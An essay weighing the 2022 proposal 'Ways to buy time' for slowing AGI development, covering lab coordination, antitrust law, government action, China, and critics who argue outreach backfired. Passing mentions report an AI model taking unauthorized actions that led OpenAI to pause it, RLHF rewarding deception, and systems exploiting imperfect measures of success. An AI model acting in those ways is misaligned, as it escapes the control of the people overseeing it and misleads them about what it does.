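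Wasil and Jimenez had run a one-day strategy retreat with a few lab employees. *Ways to buy time* proposed more ambitious programs, such as a residency run jointly by a lab and an alignment organization, where new AGI researchers and alignment researchers would become friends and collaborators. Rohin Shah wanted less coordination of this kind. He thought it took time from more useful work, and that researchers already learned about each other's results by reading papers and talking to people they knew, often before publication.

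Shah's point applies to sharing research, but friendly researchers can't promise that their employers will delay a training run. An event that helps two companies slow down needs to include people with that authority and give each company some way to check on the other. According to the 2022 proposal, one or two very capable teams could organize enough of these events, so organizing them creates little work for the dozens of researchers who were supposed to switch.

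In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators ongoing access to its offices and systems, similar to an employee's, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's offer may do more for trust than a retreat would, because evaluators with company laptops and access badges could notice a secret training run that a visiting executive would miss. But they would help an agreement on pace only if they could tell the other company what they saw. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers after a dispute about outside communication shows how sensitive sharing that information would be.

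### Agreeing to bear the cost of safety

A lab could also promise to spend more on safety if its competitors do the same. Alignment researchers call the extra cost of a safe system the "alignment tax." Larsen and colleagues estimated only about a 20% chance that OpenAI or DeepMind would by default use each of the measures that Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the funder Open Philanthropy, had suggested for AGI developed very soon. They expected greater concern about the danger to raise that chance.

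A company needs such a deal less often than it may think. OpenAI's new monitoring in 2026 used about 20% as much computing power as the models it covered. A lab that had to monitor everything at that rate on a fixed budget would have 83% of its computing power left for research. Under Gan's assumption that doubling computing power speeds up research by about 40%, its research would slow by 9%, or about a month per year. A lab with a three-month lead could slow down alone by that much for almost three years before losing its lead.

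*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes a later essay in which Scott Alexander argues that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. A company that says competition makes this unaffordable is probably exaggerating.

A long pause is different, because a lab with a three-month lead loses it within three months if it stops all capabilities research. A promise to stop only if competitors also stop would therefore be valuable. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt development if it couldn't control its models' risks, and a conditional promise would have been easier to keep. It would also be much harder to put into practice, because somebody has to verify that the others have stopped and every company has to accept the verdict. The commitments of September 2026 contained safety measures that each company could carry out on its own, while a common limit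 on pace was still a proposal.

### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

Mau warned in 2022 that ambitious coordination between labs could violate antitrust law, a risk the proposal had not discussed. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses. An agreement to delay better products is an obvious target for such a lawsuit, even if it is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

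The warning came true eight days after the lab leaders' statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

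ABC News interprets Altman's remark more innocently, as meaning that OpenAI could improve safety without waiting for a law or an exemption. Companies may slow down separately for similar reasons, so the consumers have to show that these four agreed to do it. But the lawsuit gives developers a reason to avoid saying they will slow down, because statements that help convince rivals they will wait can also become evidence of a conspiracy.

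Good intentions are not a reliable defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned its members from bidding competitively. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court ruled that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition was harmful. A group of AI companies that said competition made AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

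Safety cooperation that leaves companies free to compete carries less antitrust risk. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection and oversight. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a proposed plan. Mau had suggested working through a standard-setting organization, because the law is often more tolerant of competitors who cooperate that way.

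In November, there was still disagreement about how much further the law should go. That month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether coordinating a slower rollout should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also criticizes the companies, calling their request a ruse, and proposes its own structure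 for safety talks.

The suspicion is reasonable, and Alexander had anticipated it. He imagined regulations that let only three big companies research AGI, provided they did it slowly and carefully, which would satisfy the alignment community and delight the three companies. Alexander, who calls himself a sort of libertarian, hated the idea but was willing to accept it. Companies would have less opportunity to divide up the market if an antitrust exemption covered only a specific cap on training, required a government agency to be present, and had an expiry date. They don't need an exemption to run tests or warn each other about a dangerous model, so lacking one is a poor excuse for delaying either.

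### What could governments do that labs can't?

A government can make waiting worthwhile for a developer that distrusts its rivals by penalizing building. In Grace's game, when the danger is 10%, a developer gains seven units by building if the other waits and eight if the other builds. A penalty of more than eight units would therefore make waiting the best choice in both cases. Neither developer would need to believe in the danger or trust the other, as long as the government could detect violations.

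This is why Mau thought government action might be necessary if one leading lab ignored safety advocates and the careful labs were not far enough ahead to wait for it. He urged advocates to learn how governments work before ruling out their help. The 2022 authors admitted having little experience in this area. The American government acted quickly in June 2026, when its restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release.

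The White House was much less willing to slow the industry as a whole. ABC News lists profit, competition and pushback from President Trump among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and says the White House did not want to lose the US lead over China. Some members of Congress wanted to go further. Berkowitz suggests that the lab leaders may have backed a slower pace partly to avoid harsher rules, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. If so, the threat of a law can motivate voluntary restraint even when the law doesn't pass.

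Alexander and Amodei both thought the hardest part of the problem was that American law doesn't bind China. Amodei's essay set out several possible agreements with authoritarian governments, from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would limit how fast AI systems develop improved versions of themselves. Amodei argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer.

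Grace thought people were too quick to assume that China would refuse. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down and expect a good response. A Chinese government that believed advanced AI might escape its control would have its own reason to make the offer. By September 2026, however, Berkowitz had seen no similar change of mind among people in China's AI industry. That leaves the two countries, at best, in the position of Grace's developers at 50%, where each should wait only if it is confident that the other will.

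Computing power may give the United States more room to slow down than the three-month gap suggests. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Alexander estimated in a later essay that the country had about ten times as much computing power as China. He argued that export controls on chips mattered far more than safety rules, since the American advantage could be anywhere from 1.7 to 30 times depending on the controls. A government that wanted time for safety could therefore keep the controls and require expensive safety measures without giving up its lead. An agreement would still be needed, though the controls can make it less urgent, because China already has enough chips for some dangerous projects.

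Larsen and colleagues answered the objection that delay was intractable by saying that many ideas remained untried. People have since tried many of them, and those that required little worked better than those that required a lot. The main obstacle to limiting pace is now verification. Amodei compared such a limit to Cold War caps on missiles, but satellites could count missile silos, whereas they can find a data center but can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a more powerful model. Negotiators will need inspections that can distinguish these uses without revealing a company's secrets, and people who know how to train models are better placed than diplomats to design them.

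## Could efforts to buy time make matters worse?

Oliver Habryka thought the world would become a lot worse if many people took the advice to buy time. He explained why in what he called a quick rant, a comment on the post by Larsen and colleagues. He thought advocacy could spoil advocates' judgment and tempt them to exaggerate. Warnings about how powerful AGI will be could attract people to build it. Vague concern could turn into a fight over who controls AI and lead to bad rules. Safety-minded people who join a lab could speed it up, and researchers could distort the arguments for AI risk to fit them into machine learning papers.

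Habryka replied to the original graph of payoff by talent with a much more pessimistic one. He predicted that the vast majority of efforts to buy time would do harm, especially those by people who were not among the best at thinking about AI and had gone into outreach without first building a detailed picture of the problem. But he also considered buying time a top candidate for his own work, and he wanted more people to do it, perhaps including some around the 70th percentile. He was "very terrified" of a community of 10,000 people all attempting it.

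An example with invented numbers shows how these views can be compatible. Suppose that 90 researchers switch. Each year, the best 27 delay AGI by five days each, while the other 63 bring it forward by two days each. The whole group gains nine days a year, or 0.1 days per person, but each person needs to gain 2.4 days to make up for the lost research. If only the best 27 switch, they gain 135 days a year.

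### Does advocacy spoil people's judgment?

Habryka thought a group organized around political action was much more likely to lose its judgment than one organized around shared standards of thinking. He worried most about young people, and didn't want them to spend their first few years in the field convincing others. Someone who has spent two years telling engineers that RLHF will fail will find it hard to notice evidence that it works. He also expected advocates to find that they could gain influence by exaggerating or lying, which would drive away honest people and blur the meaning of terms like "alignment," even within the field.

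A commenter asked why the field couldn't sacrifice a little integrity to win political power, then restore that integrity once the problem was solved. Habryka answered that people would need clear judgment most when AI began to radically change the world. They also needed it for alignment research, where he saw smart people talking themselves into working on capabilities. He also argued that a movement with billions of dollars to spend attracts people who want to redirect the money, and that members who see each other reasoning badly stop trusting each other. Someone who has become slightly less honest also cares slightly less about honesty, he argued, which makes the next compromise easier.

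The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX soon gave the effective altruism movement an extreme example of integrity traded for resources. FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had funded AI safety and other causes, filed for bankruptcy the day before *Ways to buy time* appeared. The post includes a note that it was written before the crisis. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The case supports Habryka's general warning, but it is weak evidence about people who do outreach to AI labs because FTX was a financial company.

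The evidence about advocates is mostly anecdotal. A commenter who had read many AI governance papers reported often being confused by a claim, then learning that its author did not believe it and had made it to gain reputation or influence. Habryka feared this kind of dishonesty, but the report is one reader's impression, and nobody seems to have compared people who go into advocacy with similar people who stay in research.

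Larsen and colleagues had anticipated a related objection, that it feels wrong to convince outsiders of particular claims when alignment researchers disagree so much among themselves. They replied that most machine learning researchers had not seriously considered some well-supported claims, such as the claim that a system trained hard on an imperfect measure of success will exploit the imperfections. They also argued that talking to outsiders would expose alignment researchers' mistakes, because people who talk only to each other can stay wrong for a long time.

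This reply is good when the people doing the outreach want to hear objections. Shah asked why a larger InstructGPT would not keep doing what users want, and his question quickly exposed weak arguments. But those doing outreach also have to tell the field what they learn, and someone whose job is to persuade has little incentive to report losing an argument.

### How did worry about AI lead to OpenAI?

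Wentworth gave Elon Musk as an example of persuasion gone wrong. Musk was one of the first famous people the alignment community convinced that AI was dangerous. In Wentworth's telling, Musk promptly decided that the problem was too little access to AGI, and funded OpenAI, a leading lab that planned to publish its models. Wentworth said it was not uncommon to think that the harm from founding OpenAI outweighed the good from all the community's other efforts to spread the word.

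The original emails differ slightly from that account. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, the idea comes from Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "someone other than Google" should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI," and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the same proposal from public records.

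Musk contributed money and urgency. In November 2015 he told OpenAI's founders to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, and promised to cover whatever others did not. He eventually gave about $38 million, according to Legum (2026). OpenAI says he later insisted that it raise billions to be relevant against Google (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024). In a February 2016 email, Musk said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress," and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

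Musk's concern about safety was part of the motive for creating OpenAI. In April 2016, he wrote that the wise course was to approach AI with caution and make sure no one company or person controlled it, and that he and the others had created OpenAI for this reason. The plan Altman had sent him in June 2015 also made safety a central requirement.

OpenAI's founders heard the main objection within a month of the launch. In January 2016, someone whose name is missing from the archive warned Elon Musk that publishing AI openly might increase the danger, and sent him an essay by Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime, and Musk agreed.

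Wentworth therefore gave Musk too much of the credit, but the emails make the example more worrying for supporters of outreach. Three months before proposing OpenAI, Altman had written publicly that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both men understood that AI was dangerous but decided to build it because they thought somebody else would anyway. Explaining the danger more clearly would not have changed that decision, but a credible way to slow Google down might have. The 2022 plan partly accounted for this, since it required labs to have something practical to do as well as a reason to worry.

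Musk now accepts much of the criticism. He told the editor of *The Economist* that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally sped up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He was not a neutral judge, because he ran a competitor and had recently lost a lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Would others have built it anyway?

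OpenAI is one of several labs whose founders were worried about AI.

| Lab | Founded | The part that worry about AI played |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Co-founder Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Altman and Musk wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first |
| Anthropic | 2021 | The founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety |
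| xAI | 2023 | Musk promised a truth-seeking AI, which he expected to be safer |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Sutskever left OpenAI to build a safe superintelligence and nothing else |

The alignment community also helped some of them directly. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the organization now called MIRI. *Ways to buy time* lists the Singularity Summits as past examples of the coordination events it recommends. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funded and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who had spent more than two decades warning that AI could kill everyone, but MIRI's conference did help DeepMind find an investor.

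It is much harder to estimate how much all this sped up AGI. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as saying that AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it. If so, each early believer with money or talent mattered a great deal. But Google had bought DeepMind by then, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The research would have continued without OpenAI, but Google might have waited longer to build very large models and release them to the public. A few months to a few years seems a reasonable guess. With 300 alignment researchers, each month by which AGI comes sooner means 25 fewer person-years of alignment research before it arrives.

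The Musk example is a strong argument against alerting new investors and entrepreneurs, who can respond by starting another lab, but a much weaker one against talking to engineers at OpenAI or DeepMind, who are already building AGI. Larsen made this point in reply to Wentworth. He agreed that convincing people of the danger could do harm as well as good, but said he was more excited about work with the labs because they were heading for AGI anyway. He also distinguished the date when humanity could build AGI from the date when it does. If the major labs merged into one project, they might be able to build it sooner but choose to wait longer.

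Governments can also respond to warnings by trying to build AGI themselves. Wentworth mentioned a common fear that the United States would race to develop AGI to beat China, and some critics of AI safety advocates expect the US government to pursue the technology for military purposes once it believes in superintelligence. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But the commission was concerned with competition, and there is little sign that warnings about extinction persuaded it. Britain heard those warnings in 2023 and set up an institute to test models, which is much closer to what the people giving the warnings wanted.

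### Do safety researchers speed up the labs they join?

Habryka thought that talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence and trust had mainly helped build AGI faster, with little success in making the companies safer. *Ways to buy time* also warned that people concerned about alignment could increase capabilities by joining labs. Shah replied that the article it cited for this was about capabilities jobs. He guessed that most people, including many of the experts interviewed for the article, would approve of people joining safety and governance teams.

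RLHF is a good reason to doubt that a researcher's job title shows whether their work will speed up AI progress. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it to train AI on goals that are hard to write down. It later made language models much more useful. In OpenAI's own tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who worked on RLHF as a safety researcher, also led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 before founding Anthropic.

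The contribution is well documented, but its effect on the date of AGI is not. Companies had a strong commercial reason to make their models follow instructions, and they could have got part of the way by training on examples of good answers. Somebody would probably have developed something like RLHF within a few years. The influence that safety staff gained is also hard to measure. They may have made OpenAI's pauses in 2026 longer or more thorough, but those pauses lasted only weeks. If their earlier work brought AGI forward by even a few months, they have made up for little of that time so far.

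### Who controls AI, and under what rules?

Habryka thought that vague concern about safety makes people care a lot about who controls AI, so they fight over it and make worse decisions. Yet he thought the greatest danger was an accident that would be just as bad whoever was in control. The emails between OpenAI's founders support him. Musk objected to what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy," a complaint about who would own AGI.

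The fights continued after Musk left OpenAI in 2018. He later sued it for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and OpenAI responded by publishing emails, including one from November 2015 in which Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) describes a related quarrel among investors over whether companies should publish their models.

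Safety was also central to the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, according to anonymous sources cited by Fortune (2023). Sutskever disagreed with him about how quickly to sell AI products and what to do about potential harm to the public. Altman won, and Sutskever left the next year, so the more cautious side ended up weaker inside the company. But people fight over any company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so there would surely have been some struggle for control of OpenAI even if nobody had worried about extinction.

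Habryka's main example of bad rules was nuclear power. He said that environmentalists had turned people against it and that heavy regulation had not made it safer. The second claim is doubtful, because American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns and serious incidents by the 2000s than in the early 1980s, though regulation was only one possible reason. Nuclear power is also an odd example to use against buying time, since public fear did slow it down. It shows that a successful delay can have bad side effects, as countries without reactors often burned more coal.

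He also predicted that a law requiring AI systems to be transparent would be so badly designed that it would make them less transparent. California's SB 53 doesn't test this prediction, because it requires companies to publish their safety plans but doesn't require them to explain the inner workings of their models. The government's June 2026 decision to restrict Fable 5 is closer to what he feared, at least if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things.

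Woodside agreed that inexperienced people could do a lot of damage, and said he wasn't sure whether even projects by people he trusted did more good than harm. But he thought the field had to work on strategy and policy anyway, and he defended "safety culture" as much more specific than vague concern. An organization with a good safety culture looks for failures it has not seen yet and distrusts simple explanations of past failures. It watches its systems closely, adapts quickly to surprises, and lets bad news reach anyone who needs it without going through a fixed chain of command.

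None of these habits requires a lab to slow down, so a careful lab can adopt them without falling behind a careless one. OpenAI practiced some of them in 2026 when it paused its long-running model after unauthorized actions and built new tests from the incidents. Later that year it dismissed three safety researchers, which may have discouraged other staff from sharing bad news.

Habryka answered that real safety culture was just "sanity," meaning the ability to follow a long argument and see the effects of one's actions. He was glad to help people at labs think more clearly, even though this might also make them better at building AGI. He was much less keen on getting them to support the alignment community and repeat its slogans. Woodside mostly agreed, but found it strange to discount the resources that such support could bring. Judging a lab by what it spends and how it handles failures,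 rather than by what it says about safety, would address most of both men's concerns.

### Has there been a backlash?

Thiel had once funded Eliezer Yudkowsky, but in 2025, according to Gizmodo, he told an audience that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer." By September 2026 lab leaders who asked for a slower pace were also being accused of wanting to shape regulation in their own favor.

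Distrust also came from the left. In January 2024 a commenter on *Ways to buy time* wrote that educated, left-leaning people online seemed to believe that AI art is bad, that capitalism is the real danger, and that the companies talk about extinction as hype to win favorable regulation. This is one person's impression, but it matches a suspicion that Trump administration officials later expressed about the request for an antitrust exemption.

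Clumsy outreach may have made these reactions worse, but most of them had other causes. Investors will oppose anyone who threatens to limit a profitable technology, however politely. Companies that ask for rules on their own industry also invite suspicion. The issue had not split neatly along party lines by late 2026, when a Republican and a Democratic senator were co-sponsoring a bill to let labs share information about threats.

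### What do people come to believe?

Shah worried that people might support caution for the wrong reasons. He thought the case for wide-scale outreach depended on hoping that "a mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" would persuade people to slow down, and guessed that it would do net harm. False beliefs can lead to useless solutions. For example, someone who thinks the danger is a conscious machine that hates people may relax when a chatbot is friendly.

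But Shah also expected people to take AI risk much more seriously as AGI became easier to imagine, whatever the alignment community did. He saw his own job as adding some good beliefs to the many that would spread. Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. ChatGPT is a much likelier cause than the few hundred people who worked on AI safety. The surveys do not show whether this concern rests on accurate beliefs, but safety researchers would not have prevented it by keeping quiet.

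Habryka saw similar confusion among machine learning researchers. To reach them, people had rewritten the arguments for AI risk as machine learning papers, and he thought the result was often terrible. Some readers concluded that alignment meant teaching moral philosophy to AI, or that OpenAI had already aligned its language models. When Woodside asked whether these topics were really irrelevant, Habryka said they almost entirely were. Training a model to classify sentences as utilitarian or not seemed useless to him, and he thought RLHF rewards a model for deceiving people.

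Woodside did not strongly support RLHF, but pointed out that developers could reduce the reward for deception by attacking the model during training or examining its inner workings. So part of what Habryka called distortion was a technical disagreement about which methods help. Hobbhahn's conversations with academics are better evidence for Habryka's criticism, since many PhD students wanted to relabel their existing projects as safety research. *Ways to buy time* reprinted Habryka's whole criticism of these papers in a footnote and told anyone doing outreach to be aware of it.

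### Can a plan need rare skill and half the field?

The 2022 authors, who shared many of Habryka's concerns, warned in the follow-up post that careless outreach could make AGI researchers lose respect for the community, and that even meetings between labs could produce new ideas for making AI more powerful. They asked readers to contact them before doing anything risky. This is sensible advice for a handful of projects, but three people can't supervise 90 others. If those 90 researchers passed Shah's test of arguments at the same rate as the people he tried it on, only nine or ten could make a case for working on alignment that he found sound.

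To limit the risk, the authors wanted most people to work on technical projects that had little potential for harm. They thought empirical work on alignment arguments required little besides technical skill. Shah doubted that even these projects could use many people. He worried about misleading demonstrations and wanted new written resources only from the 20 or so people who could argue the case well. For other reasons, he approved of finding flaws in alignment proposals, but he thought that if lab researchers noticed all the criticism, they would mostly conclude that alignment researchers disagreed too much to be worth listening to.

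Dividing the work would address much of this concern. Many researchers could build demonstrations and look for flaws in proposals, while a few experienced people checked the results and decided which ones to take to a lab. Most of the harm that Habryka and Shah feared comes from presenting weak or misleading work to outsiders, and a flawed experiment does little damage if a colleague catches the flaw first. But the researchers building demonstrations would still be doing work very close to alignment research.

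Many people may also be able to deliver a simpler message honestly. The commenter from January 2024 suggested telling the public that labs are trying to build something smarter than people, that the leading experts disagree about the danger, and that an unnecessary slowdown would be a much smaller mistake than human extinction. Small errors of detail would not undermine this argument, and a speaker doesn't have to pretend to know how AGI will fail. Someone who isn't an alignment researcher could make the argument, but it would not convince a skeptical engineer who asks about InstructGPT.
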